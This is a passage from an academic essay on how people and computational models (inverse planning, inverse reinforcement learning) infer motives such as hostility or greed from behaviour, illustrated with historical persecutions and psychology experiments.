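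By the same reasoning, an observer should infer little about a person if almost anyone in his position would have done the same. People often infer too much anyway. In 1967, Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays about Fidel Castro. The students thought that the writers of favourable essays liked Castro, even after learning that the writers had not chosen their side. Psychologists call this correspondence bias. It would lead a reader to attribute too much of the shooting at Józefów to conviction and too little to pressure from comrades.

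Some of what looks like bias may be sound reasoning. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) give the example of a museum visitor who drops $5 into a donation jar, perhaps while a stern attendant watches. Generosity and the attendant could each explain the gift, so they model the observer as weighing probabilities. Suppose that 90 per cent of convinced policemen would shoot under pressure, and 60 per cent of reluctant ones. A convinced policeman is then 1.5 times as likely to shoot as a reluctant one, so an observer who inferred nothing from a shooting would also be mistaken. She infers too much only if she underestimates the pressure.

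### Gain and provocation

Glenn Reeder and three colleagues argued in 2002 that observers use a person's circumstances to infer his motive, as well as to decide how much of his behavior the circumstances explain. In their studies, people read about someone who hurt another person, either for his own gain or because the other person had provoked him. Readers thought worse of the aggressor who stood to gain, because they saw his motive as selfish. If they had only made allowances for circumstances, they should have judged the two aggressors alike, since the circumstances encouraged aggression in both cases.

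If readers of history judge in the same way, evidence of provocation will make a persecutor look better and evidence of profit will make him look worse, even if neither was his reason. Someone who knows that rebels had attacked police posts may think an army acted out of revenge when it wanted land. An inventory of confiscated goods may lead a reader to attribute an expulsion to greed, even if the ruler would have expelled the minority without any profit.

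Observers can judge an aggressor harshly without inferring malice. *Judgements of aggression serving personal versus prosocial purposes* reports two studies in which students judged someone who had hit another person. University students judged him about equally harshly whether he was hostile or wanted something for himself. High school students thought the selfish aggressor was more wrong and deserved more punishment than the hostile one. Both groups were more lenient if he had hit someone for the good of others, and also if he was attractive, though attractiveness is no evidence of motive.

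Moral disagreement may distort readers' judgements too. According to Bauman and Helzer, people are especially prone to blame others' beliefs and offences on defects of character when they think morality is at stake. Most modern readers disagree with Aquinas about executing heretics, so they may see cruelty in someone who thought he was doing his duty.

### Harm as a side effect

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. The chairman hears that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. He answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. Half of the participants read a version with "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read about harm, 82 per cent said that the chairman had harmed the environment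 intentionally, while only 23 per cent of the others said that he had helped it intentionally.

In a second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order sent soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally, but only 30 per cent said he had acted intentionally when his order took soldiers out of it. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones only 1.4 for praise. Knobe suggested that this difference between blame and praise might explain the difference in judgments about intention.

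Many later studies found the same pattern, but researchers disagree about why it occurs. *The Knobe Effect* (Feltz) divides their explanations into those that appeal to people's concept of intentional action and those that don't. *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (Machery 2008) proposes one of the first kind, that people see a bad side effect as a cost the agent accepts for a benefit, and regard such costs as intentional. In one of Machery's stories, a man buying a large drink learns that the price has gone up by a dollar, and doesn't care. Nearly everyone said that he paid the extra dollar intentionally. In another version, the drink comes with a souvenir cup, and fewer than half said that he got the cup intentionally.

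Nobody does anything wrong in Machery's stories, so blame can't explain that result. But the customer has to pay the dollar to get his drink, whereas harming the environment doesn't help the chairman make money. People may therefore have different reasons for calling the payment and the harm intentional.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman gave an explanation of the second kind. Saying that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally sounds like an excuse, so people may call the harm intentional to make clear that he is to blame. In his reply, Knobe notes that Adams and Steadman accept his finding about how people use the word "intentionally". They doubt that it reveals what people mean by intentional action.

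On any of these accounts, a reader of history will tend to count foreseen harm as intended and foreseen benefit as unintended, which would make the past look more hostile than it was. She may treat the drowning of exiles in the Channel as part of Edward's plan, but give Richelieu no credit for the safety of the Jews he protected for their trade.

The error, though, is about intent rather than motive. Knobe's participants could call the harm intentional and still believe that the chairman cared only about profit. A reader exaggerates terminal hostility only if she also assumes that the persecutor wanted the harm for its own sake. Someone who labels a massacre "intentional" for a data set may not assume this, but someone who uses the data might. Monroe, Reeder and James (2015) found in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* that the way an act is described affects how intentional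 people think it was, so a chronicler's choice of verb may influence what his readers infer.

Psychologists also disagree about whether people decide what someone intended before they blame him. *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012) contrasts theories in which blame follows judgements about the person's mind with theories in which blame comes first, and tries to combine them. If blame comes first, readers will see more intent in an act the more it disgusts them, whatever the evidence.

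Kupfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mental states* that people are stricter about evidence of someone's state of mind when they blame than when they praise. Blame can provoke retaliation, while praise carries little risk, so people base praise more on what someone did and what came of it. This is hard to reconcile with Knobe's results, in which people gave little praise for a good outcome and readily found intent behind a bad one. They could both be right if people look harder for evidence before blaming someone but need less of it to call a harm intentional. If fear of retaliation makes people careful, historians judging dead persecutors may be less careful than jurors.

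### Love of one's own side, hatred of the other

The observers in these experiments had no stake in the story, but Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, studied people judging their own adversaries. They first asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans what motivated one of the two parties in political conflict. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rating their own party gave love of its members 4.5 and hatred of the other party 3.6. Those rating the opposing party gave love 3.5 and hatred 4.6.

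They then asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("certainly no") to 4 ("certainly yes").

| Who answered | Whose motives | Love of their own side | Hatred of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israelis | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis | Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
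| Palestinians | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians | Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Israelis and Palestinians each thought that their own side was motivated more by love than by hatred, and the other side more by hatred than by love. Israelis and Palestinians gave almost the same rating to Palestinian hatred, 3.27 and 3.29, and disagreed mainly about whether Palestinians also acted from love. When rating Israelis, they disagreed mostly about hatred. So observers may misjudge an enemy by missing the enemy's other motives, even when they are right that the enemy hates them.

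The ratings don't show which side was mistaken, because people may judge themselves too kindly as well as their enemies too harshly. The economic games provide better evidence. Most players preferred helping their own group to hurting rivals, though less so when the rivals were the moral enemies in Weisel and Böhm's study. Love and hatred also don't correspond exactly to instrumental and terminal hostility. Someone who hates a group may attack it only to make himself safer, and the questions didn't mention fear, greed or revenge.

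In another survey, of 498 Israelis, those who more strongly attributed Palestinian violence to hatred were less willing to negotiate and more inclined to think that Palestinians could not change. The correlations were about 0.2 to 0.3, so this belief accounted for only a small part of the variation in attitudes. People who already opposed a deal may have been more inclined to see hatred as the motive.

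Waytz and colleagues then tested whether money would make people more accurate. They told 331 Democrats and Republicans that their ratings of the opposing party would be compared with that party's own answers. Some were also told they could earn $12 for accuracy. On the seven-point scale, people without this offer rated the other party 5.3 for hatred and 3.9 for love, while those with it gave ratings of 4.4 for hatred and 4.7 for love. The people offered money were also slightly more optimistic about reaching agreement, but not reliably more willing to negotiate.

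Waytz and colleagues suggest that the bonus made people think harder about the other side, or gave them a reason to be fair to it. People may instead have guessed how their opponents would describe themselves, without necessarily believing that description. When participants rated their own parties, the averages were 4.1 for hatred and 4.7 for love, close to the guesses of those who could earn the bonus.

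Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, replicated the asymmetry between the parties among 635 American partisans in 2018 and another 641 in 2019, at about the same strength as in the original study. They also measured how threatened people felt by the other party. People who felt one standard deviation more threatened than average rated the other party about a point worse on love minus hatred, while their ratings of their own party hardly changed. Feeling threatened could lead people to see hatred, or the reverse. The replication covers only American politics, so it doesn't test how well the results from Israelis and Palestinians hold up.

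Which way readers of history err depends on whom they identify with. A Protestant reading about Catholic burnings may see too much hatred and too little concern for other Catholics' souls, and a Catholic reading the same records may do the reverse. The Protestant's mistake should be worse if they still regard the Catholic Church as a threat. Jones and Davis's method doesn't predict this difference between readers, because the persecutors rejected the same options whichever church the reader belongs to. However, readers may know more about what their own side was trying to protect.

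### Victims and perpetrators

Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990), in *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, asked people to describe one time someone had angered them and one time they had angered someone else. As perpetrators, people usually gave understandable reasons for their actions and treated the incident as isolated and finished. As victims, they tended to describe the other person's act as arbitrary or incomprehensible and stressed its lasting harm.

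People may have remembered worse incidents when describing themselves as victims. Stillwell and Baumeister (1997), in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, avoided this problem by giving everyone the same story and asking them to retell it after identifying with either the victim or the perpetrator. Both groups distorted the story to about the same extent, in opposite directions. The difference also doesn't depend on victims and perpetrators being different kinds of people. Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005), in *Being hurt and hurting others*, collected both kinds of account from each of 112 children and teenagers and found them equally long and detailed.

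A historian who relies on victims may therefore see cruelty without a purpose and treat separate attacks as one long campaign. If she relies on perpetrators, she may accept reasons they supplied afterwards and miss a real pattern. The accounts studied were of everyday quarrels, so the distortions in accounts of a massacre could be larger or smaller. Victims of a massacre are also right that its harm lasts.

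Baumeister's victims often found the act incomprehensible, whereas the adversaries in Waytz's surveys attributed their opponents' acts to hatred. Incomprehension could lead to that explanation. A victim who can't see what her attacker gained sees only her own suffering as the result, and may wrongly conclude that he wanted it, even if she has no prejudice against him. A survivor may therefore be an excellent witness to what a guard did but a poor one to why he did it. The guard knows more about his reasons but has more cause to lie. Oswald Rufeisen was both a potential victim of the policemen at Mir and their colleague, so it is hard to predict which way his account would be biased.

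## Inverse planning: how a model infers helping and hindering

When a survivor can't see what her attacker gained and concludes that he wanted her to suffer, she is reasoning backwards from his act to a goal that would make sense of it. Cognitive scientists have turned this kind of reasoning into a computer model called inverse planning. The model calculates what an agent would probably do if it had each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to find which goals best explain what the agent did.

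The inferred goal depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. In *Theory-based Social Goal Inference*, Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008) showed 20 people animations of a red dot and a green dot in a space divided by a wall. When the red dot moved towards the green one despite having an exit behind it, viewers thought it wanted to approach. Without that exit, viewers were no longer sure, since a dot trying to escape might have gone the same way. Inverse planning predicted this change. A simpler model, based only on whether the dots were getting closer together, could not explain how people's judgements varied with the position of the gaps in the wall.

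### The reward for helping and hindering

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, applied the method to agents that care how another agent fares. Two characters, Small and Large, move around a maze that contains a flower and a tree. Small wants to reach one of these objects, but about 40 per cent of its moves fail. Large's moves always succeed, and it can push Small. Large may want the flower or the tree for itself, or it may want to help or hinder Small.

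Small's reward in each frame is what its position is worth to it, minus the cost of its action. Moving costs 1 and staying put costs 0.1. If Large has a social goal, its reward depends on Small's:

Large's reward = ρ × (Small's expected reward) − (the cost of Large's own action).

A positive ρ means that Large wants to help Small, and a negative ρ means that it wants to hinder. The size of ρ measures how much Large cares about Small compared with its own effort. Suppose Small is resting on the flower, which is worth 1 to it in each frame. Staying there takes 0.1 in effort, so Small gets 0.9. If ρ is 3, Large gains 2.7 per frame and has reason to leave Small alone. If ρ is −3, Large loses 2.7 per frame and is willing to put in 1 unit of effort to push Small away. It even gains when Small wastes effort on a failed move, because a negative ρ turns Small's loss into a gain for Large.

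The formula doesn't refer to specific actions such as pushing or blocking. Depending on the layout of the maze, Large might help by pushing Small towards the flower, moving a boulder or getting out of the way. To choose well, Large has to predict what Small will do, so Ullman and colleagues assume that Large knows Small's goal. An observer knows neither character's goal and has to infer both.

### From moves to probabilities

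For each goal that Large might have, the model calculates the total reward Large could expect after going up, down, left or right, or staying put. A softmax rule with β = 2 turns these totals into a probability for each action. The four goals start out equally likely, and the model updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule as Large moves.

Suppose Large is on the flower and steps off it, into Small's path. If Large wants the flower and it is worth 1 per frame, stepping off and coming back loses one frame's enjoyment and incurs the penalty for two moves. That is about 2.8 worse than staying for those two frames, so Large would step off this way only about 0.4 per cent of the time. If a hindering Large would do so 60 per cent of the time, seeing the move multiplies the odds that Large is hindering by about 150.

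The result depends on whether Large can enjoy the flower from a distance. A drinking fountain is useful only to someone standing next to it, but people can enjoy a flower from across a room. If Large could enjoy the flower from anywhere in the maze, though less from farther away, it would lose less by stepping off and would do so about 2 per cent of the time. The observer doesn't know whether Large can enjoy the object from a distance, how much Large likes it or how much Large cares about Small, so the model averages over a range of possibilities.

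### How well the model matched people

Ullman and colleagues made 24 scenarios, each 16 frames long, and showed 20 adults the full version of each and three versions that stopped earlier. After each of these 96 clips, the adults said whether Large's goal was the flower, the tree, helping or hindering, and how confident they were.

The researchers compared inverse planning with a model that used ten visual cues, such as how far Large had just moved and whether it was getting closer to Small. They fitted the cue weights to the viewers' judgements. The table gives the correlation between each model's probabilities and those judgements.

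| Judgement | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Which social goal, helping or hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The overall difference is small because cues work well when the goal is an object. If Large is getting closer to the tree, it probably wants the tree. But if Large is getting closer to Small, it may be about to push Small towards the flower or away from it, so distance alone is weak evidence of whether Large is friendly. The cues also transferred poorly to new situations. When the researchers fitted them to scenarios where nobody moved a boulder, the correlation was only 0.42 in scenarios where somebody did.

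Viewers' judgments matched those of the inverse planning model most closely after the full clips, when both favoured the same goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios. Earlier in the clips, the judgments sometimes differed. In one scenario, Small was about to enter the room with the flower when Large pushed it one step forward and then left for the tree. Viewers took the push as strong evidence of helping. Under the model it was not strong evidence, because Small hardly needed the push and Large could have saved itself the effort. People may give others credit for a kind gesture even when it achieves little.

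These correlations measure agreement with 20 people's judgments, not accuracy about anyone's motives. Ullman and colleagues chose the range of reward strengths partly because it fitted their scenarios well, so the inverse planning model was also tuned somewhat to the data, though much less than the cue model.

### Passing both objects, then blocking

In one scenario, a few moves can change what an observer infers about Large's goal. In the first seven frames, Large passes over both objects, and each time it reaches one, an observer could reasonably think it has achieved its goal. In the eighth frame, it steps off the second object and blocks Small, which is heading there. It stays in the way for the rest of the clip.

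Large's step off the object was strong evidence of hindering for both the viewers and the inverse planning model. If Large had wanted either object, it should have stopped there, and if it had wanted to help, it should have let Small through. The cue model also rated hindering as more likely, but with much less confidence. Even eight frames later, it did not clearly favor hindering over helping.

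Large's hostility became clear only after it gave up the objects. If it had stopped on Small's object, it would have been just as much of an obstacle, but wanting the object would have explained its conduct. In the one full clip where viewers and the model favoured different goals, both were close to undecided between hindering and wanting the flower. Similarly, if expulsion always brings land, telling hostility from a desire for land requires a case where the two motives would lead to different actions.

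### Obstruction for a reason not on the list

In everyday English, someone can hinder a rival for many reasons. A goalkeeper hinders a striker to win the match and may wish him well in everything else. In Ullman and colleagues' model, a hindering agent's hostility is always terminal, so anyone who reads the model's output as a statement about motive will find malice wherever "hinder" has the highest probability.

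The model allows for instrumental obstruction if the benefit lies inside the maze. Two characters can't occupy the same square, so a Large that wants the flower has a reason to push Small off it. The model has difficulty when the benefit lies outside the maze. For example, Large might block Small to discourage it from coming back, because Large wants the flower to itself another day. The next table uses the 0.4 per cent from the earlier calculation and invented figures for the other goals.

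| Large's goal | Chance of making the blocking move | Probability if the list has four goals | Probability if it also has deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Tree | 1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Help | 1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Hinder | 60% | 96% | 49% |
| Deter Small from returning | 60% | Not considered | 49% |

With four possible goals, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to Large wanting Small to fail. Adding deterrence as a fifth cuts that probability to about half, although Large's behavior is the same. More frames of blocking won't distinguish the two motives if an agent with either one would keep blocking. Seeing what Large does when Small gives up and heads for the tree would help, because an agent that only wanted to protect the flower would let Small go, while a hostile one would follow.

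The experiment doesn't show that viewers saw malice either. They could choose only from the four goals, so someone who thought Large was guarding the flower would probably have had to choose "hinder". Seeing malice was reasonable in the maze because the researchers said that each clip showed two new characters, who had no past quarrel to avenge and no obvious future to plan for, whereas persecutors and their victims usually have both.

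A longer list only partly solves the problem, because a model can't identify a single reward function from behaviour if the list includes them all. It also matters whether the list includes mixtures of goals. Ullman (2015), in *On the Nature and Origin of Intuitive Theories*, gives the example of a parent who wants both to get coffee and to move a child nearer to its toy. He left such cases out to keep social and selfish goals distinct, though he thought they would be easy to add. The 2009 version would have to classify a ruler who wanted both the land and the minority's ruin as wanting only one of them.

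### When the agent is mistaken

Ullman also imagines a woman who suddenly finds herself on Odysseus's ship. She watches the sailors tie their king to the mast and tighten the ropes when he begs them to let him go. Unless she knows that the Sirens' song lures men to their deaths, she will think the sailors are sadists, even though she is right about what they did.

In the 2009 model, both characters know the maze and Large knows what Small wants, so an agent can't do harm through a mistaken attempt to help. A persecutor who thought he was saving a heretic's soul was, like Odysseus's sailors, thwarting someone in order to protect him, though the danger he saw may not have existed. The model would have to classify him as hindering. Ullman recognises that once false beliefs are possible, several incompatible explanations may each be highly probable, and he reports later work with an extended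 model that accounts for what agents can see.

An observer who is already sure of someone's motives can also use that person's actions to learn about the world. Ullman describes a child whose mother slaps her wrist as she reaches for a hot stove. If the child is sure that her mother means well, she learns that the stove is dangerous. Likewise, a townsman who was sure that his bishop acted from love might conclude from a burning that heretics were dangerous, and the burning would then strengthen the belief that seemed to justify it.

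### Hostile agents that look selfish

Observers can miss malice as well as see it where there is none. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, adapted Ullman's model to a kitchen where a robot can help or hinder a cube of cheese that wants to reach a coloured tile. In their version, the robot can want a tile for itself and also care about the cheese. Because they set the robot's motives, they could check whether viewers inferred them correctly.

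When Chandra and colleagues let a hostile robot pursue its goals, only 29 per cent of viewers' answers identified it as hindering. In one such animation, the robot goes to the green tile and stands on it, which keeps the cheese away. A viewer can't tell whether it wants to obstruct the cheese or only wants the tile. The figure may also be low because the robot and the cheese hardly met in some clips. The researchers then used a program to find moves that would make the hostility as clear as possible, and the figure rose to 62 per cent. In one of these clips, the robot pushes the cheese into a corner and blocks the way to the green tile, but never steps onto the tile.

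They also showed that the same action can look helpful or hostile depending on where the story starts. They had the program write two different scenes to precede a single push. In one, a table blocks the cheese's shortest route, so the push sends it the long way round to its tile and looks helpful. In the other, the cheese is heading straight for its tile and the same push looks hostile. A chronicle that begins with the massacre likewise leaves out earlier events that could change how we interpret it.

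An agent that knows it is being watched can exploit this kind of inference. Ullman's model assumes that Large acts to achieve its goal in the maze, not to impress an audience. If a ruler offered heretics the chance to recant because it made him look merciful, he would violate that assumption, and the model would overestimate his goodwill toward them.

### What infants see

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that people must share assumptions about what others want to understand one another's motives. Infancy is one place to look for the origin of those assumptions, and experiments on infants helped inspire Ullman's model. In 2007, the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants aged six and ten months a character that kept failing to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up and a hinderer pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either, most chose the helper. They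 also chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer.

Damian Scarf and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). The climber bounced in some scenes, and infants might just have liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this explanation against a social one by varying whether the climber looked towards its goal. She concluded that the infants' preference depended on the climber's gaze, as we would expect if infants must understand what the climber wants before they can recognise help.

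Infants' preference for helpers now looks doubtful. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Half of their 32 infants reached for the helper. ManyBabies 4 tested about a thousand infants in 37 laboratories, and roughly half of those in the final analysis chose the helper. Its report, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), concludes that the preference either is weaker than earlier studies suggested, appears later or doesn't exist. A smaller study, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), found that infants looked more at helpers in an online test but did not reliably evaluate characters who behaved inconsistently. Looking is a different measure from reaching, and these infants were slightly older than most of those in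 ManyBabies 4.

This weakens the case that people judge helpers and hinderers in much the same way from birth, though it doesn't count against Ullman's results, which came from adults. If people learn to make these judgements, those who grow up in different societies may learn to make them differently. Even a reliable preference for helpers wouldn't show that infants recognise malice, since they might avoid a character that gets in others' way without any idea of why it does so.

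### Goals, relations and strength together

Ullman's maze is very simple. In *PHASE*, Aviv Netanyahu (not the historian of the Inquisition), Shu and colleagues (2021) created 500 animations in which two agents move through a more realistic space, where they have limited vision and differ in strength. A weak agent may fail to move an object however hard it tries, and an observer who overlooks its weakness may think it doesn't want to help.

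The inverse planning program starts with 15 guesses about the agents' goals, relations and strengths. It simulates each guess and compares the result with the real animation. Then it revises the guesses, concentrating on the stretches where the simulated agents strayed furthest from the real ones, and repeats this over six rounds. On 100 test animations, the program correctly identified 87 per cent of goals and 88 per cent of relations, while people identified 97 and 99 per cent. Two neural networks learned from examples without simulating any plans. The better one on each task identified only 49 per cent of goals and 77 per cent of relations.

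Unlike the correlations in Ullman's study, these figures measure accuracy, because Netanyahu and colleagues knew the goals they had given the agents. But they gave the agents only a few kinds of motive. An agent's reward is

(1 − |α|) × (reward from its own goal) + α × (reward from the other agent's goal) − (the cost of acting),

where α is 1 for an agent that helps, −1 for one that hinders and 0 for one that pursues its own goal. When α is −1, the first term disappears, so a hindering agent wants nothing except the other's failure. No agent in these animations obstructs another partly from spite and partly for gain. The program's success therefore doesn't show that it could recognise mixed motives in people.

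Another problem is that Netanyahu and colleagues label a relation adversarial both when one agent hinders the other and when the two want incompatible things, such as the same object in different places. The first is terminal hostility, while the second need not involve any hostility. The separate labels for goals distinguish the two cases, but anyone who kept only the label "adversarial" would lose that information, much as a historian would by recording that two communities were enemies without saying what they fought over.

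### When several causes compete

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, extended the method from mazes to short stories about everyday life. In one, two people eat from the same burrito. They may be very hungry, they may have no knife to cut it with, or they may be close enough not to mind. The model gives each act a score:

score = (desire × how far the act satisfies it) − effort − discomfort.

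People feel more discomfort when an act exposes them to each other more, as biting the same burrito does, and less when they are more intimate. Intimacy, a strong desire for the burrito, and the effort of fetching a knife can all explain why two people share bites, so evidence for one weakens the case for the others. Sharing bites is weaker evidence that they are close if the nearest knife is far away, and stronger evidence that they wanted the burrito badly if we know they have only just met.

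Six experiments with 1,554 American participants found that people reason this way. For stories left out of the fitting, the model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with participants' average changes of opinion. A version without relationships couldn't explain why the same act implied a stronger desire between strangers than between friends, and a version with only discomfort couldn't explain why hunger or a missing knife made sharing less revealing. The researchers adjusted the full model after seeing some of its errors, giving more weight to certain alternatives, so its fit is slightly less impressive than if they had fixed everything in advance.

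People's inferences also depend on which options they think the pair rejected, as in Jones and Davis's account. If the food truck was about to close, sharing may have been the only way for both to eat, and it would reveal little about their relationship. Chen and colleagues used a language model to suggest alternatives, typically two to four per story, so that they didn't have to list every option by hand. For a medieval expulsion, a language model might suggest alternatives that seem obvious now but would not have occurred to the ruler.

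If the same logic applies to persecution, a man who denounces a close friend must have a stronger motive than one who denounces a stranger. That motive could be hatred or a threat to his own life, so learning of such a threat should make us less confident that he hated his friend. Chen and colleagues did not test hostile acts. Their model also treats each pair as a single planner with shared desires, which suits two people who decide to share a meal but leaves out acts that one person commits against another's will.

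## Inverse reinforcement learning compared with inverse planning

Inverse planning models explain how people judge a stranger from a few actions. Engineers who use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually want a reward function to give to a machine, and they often have thousands of observations to learn it from. The two methods use nearly the same calculation, so they have similar trouble recognising hostility.

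### How IRL picks one reward function

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so an IRL method needs a rule for choosing one. To see how much the rule matters, take ruler A again, who gives up 3 to expel a minority and gains 6 overall once he has the land next year. Suppose we know the cost and this advantage, but not how much he values the land or the minority's ruin. Any two rewards fit his conduct if

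(reward for ruin) + 0.9 × (reward for land) = 9.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) introduced the maximum margin approach, which favours reward functions that make the observed policy much better than the alternatives. It also penalizes large rewards, which, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, keeps the reward function simple, with rewards in only a few states. Among the combinations that fit ruler A, the penalty favours 9 for ruin and nothing for land, because the reward for land is delayed and would have to be larger to have the same effect. The method would then misclassify a greedy ruler as malicious. But if he enjoyed the land every year from then on, a reward of 1 a year would explain his conduct, and the penalty would favour greed as the explanation.

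In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir assigned a probability to every reward function instead of selecting one. They started with a prior, assumed softmax choice and updated by Bayes' rule. They proved that Ng and Russell's method is a special case. When the full optimal policy is known, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a prior with a sharp peak at zero. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero gives a different answer for ruler A, with average rewards of about 5.0 for ruin and 4.5 for land.

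They also proved that a program acting for someone whose rewards are uncertain does best on average by following the average reward function. Suppose the ruler is either purely malicious, with ruin worth 9, or purely greedy, with land worth 10. If the two are equally likely, ruin has an average reward of 4.5. That is more than the 3 the ruler loses by an expulsion, so the program would expel a minority with no land. If greed is nine times as likely as malice, the average is 0.9 and the program would leave the minority alone.

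*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses a different principle. We can treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as land and ruin, as Abbeel and Ng did in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). The maximum entropy method then looks for behaviour that produces each feature as often as the person did but is otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes no more than the data require. The program guesses the weights, works out the softmax policy they imply and calculates how often each feature would occur. It raises the weight of any feature that occurred more often in reality, lowers the weight of any that occurred less often, and repeats until the counts match. Ruin and land always occur together here, so if both weights start at zero, they rise together.

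| | Reward for ruin | Reward for land |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler A's real motives | 0 | 10 |
| Maximum margin, with a penalty on large rewards | 9 | 0 |
| Bayesian average, with a bell-shaped prior | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Maximum entropy, with both weights starting at zero | 5.0 | 4.5 |

All four rows fit the ruler's conduct equally well, and none of the methods recovers his motives. The maximum entropy method's estimate that he is about half malicious comes only from the program's starting point.

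Predictive accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between the methods, because methods that would describe ruler A very differently can predict behaviour about equally well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the maximum entropy method correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' paths in a held-out sample. On the same task, a maximum margin method scored about 75 per cent and a Bayesian one about 77.

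### One equation, two uses

Bayesian IRL applies Bayes' rule to a series of acts, multiplying the prior probability of each reward function by the softmax probability of every act. Ullman's model worked in essentially the same way when it inferred what Large wanted in the maze, but with goals in place of reward functions. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) relied on this overlap in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* when they set up Bayesian IRL for comparison with their own model. Following early inverse planning studies, they gave each goal a reward only when the agent reached it and made all goals equally likely at the start.

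What differs is how researchers use the equation.

| | IRL | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A reward function that predicts behaviour or guides a machine | A model of how people judge goals |
| Candidates | Any set of weights on features of the situation | A few named goals, which may refer to another agent's goals |
| Source of the prior | Usually convenience, such as a preference for small rewards | What an observer might expect, often that all goals are equally likely |
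| Amount of data | Often thousands of histories | Often a few moves |
| Test of success | Predicting new behaviour, or recovering the known rewards of simulated agents | Agreement with people's judgements |

The two methods can differ greatly in the scale of their studies. Google estimated a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says that the recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) compared its model with the judgements of 46 people. Each read several short descriptions of a game show and rated how likely it was that the player wanted the gold, silver or bronze trophy.

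The usual tests, predicting behavior for IRL and matching human judgments for inverse planning, would not reliably catch a mistake about motives. An IRL program could attribute a greedy ruler's expulsions to malice and still predict the next one. An inverse planning model that reproduced people's prejudices about their enemies would match their judgments closely and be wrong for the same reasons. Simulations provide better evidence because researchers know the true rewards. Ramachandran and Amir's method estimated those rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's did, but the researchers had written the rewards themselves, and real people's motives may have a different structure.

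The prior is another weak point for IRL. Ramachandran and Amir suggest fitting it to the problem. For a computer game about finding treasure, they used a prior that gives similar rewards to similar situations. This is sensible when researchers know how the game works, but such priors describe the shape of a reward function, not what people tend to want. To infer a ruler's motives, we would need a prior that reflects how common greed, fear and malice are among rulers.

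### Slips and bad plans

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought softmax choice was a poor model of human error. It treats every odd act as a separate slip, whereas people often look only a few steps ahead and then carry out a bad plan. In their model, an agent therefore plans for a limited time, acts on the result and then plans again.

They tested it on ten recordings of an agent collecting keys to reach one of three gems. Six of the recordings included wasted effort or failure. The new model's estimates correlated at 0.89 with the judgements of eight people, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. In one recording, the agent turned back to fetch a second key that it needed for the blue gem. People took this as a sign that it wanted the blue gem, but Bayesian IRL still gave the yellow one the highest probability, because an agent that makes random slips might easily retrace its steps. Eight people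 is a very small sample, though the gap is large.

The difference matters for costly persecutions. Ruler A would expel a landless minority by mistake about 5 per cent of the time. The chance of three independent mistakes would be about one in 9,000, so malice would look almost certain. If a single miscalculation led to all three expulsions, they would be much less surprising. A historian who knows that a king had one adviser and one disastrous financial plan should not count each year of the plan as new evidence of hatred.

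An odd act may also have a reason that nobody recorded. Kang proves that maximum entropy IRL and economists' usual model of choice predict the same behaviour, so records of behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. Economists attribute the apparent randomness to passing considerations that the observer can't see, while the maximum entropy model assumes that the agent gets some reward from varying its choices. A ruler who expels one landless community may have made a mistake, or may have owed money to one of its members.

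### The blocking agent in both methods

When Large gave up an object in the maze to stand in Small's way, inverse planning rated hindering as Large's most likely goal. Bayesian IRL would give the same result with the same four goals and the same model of Small.

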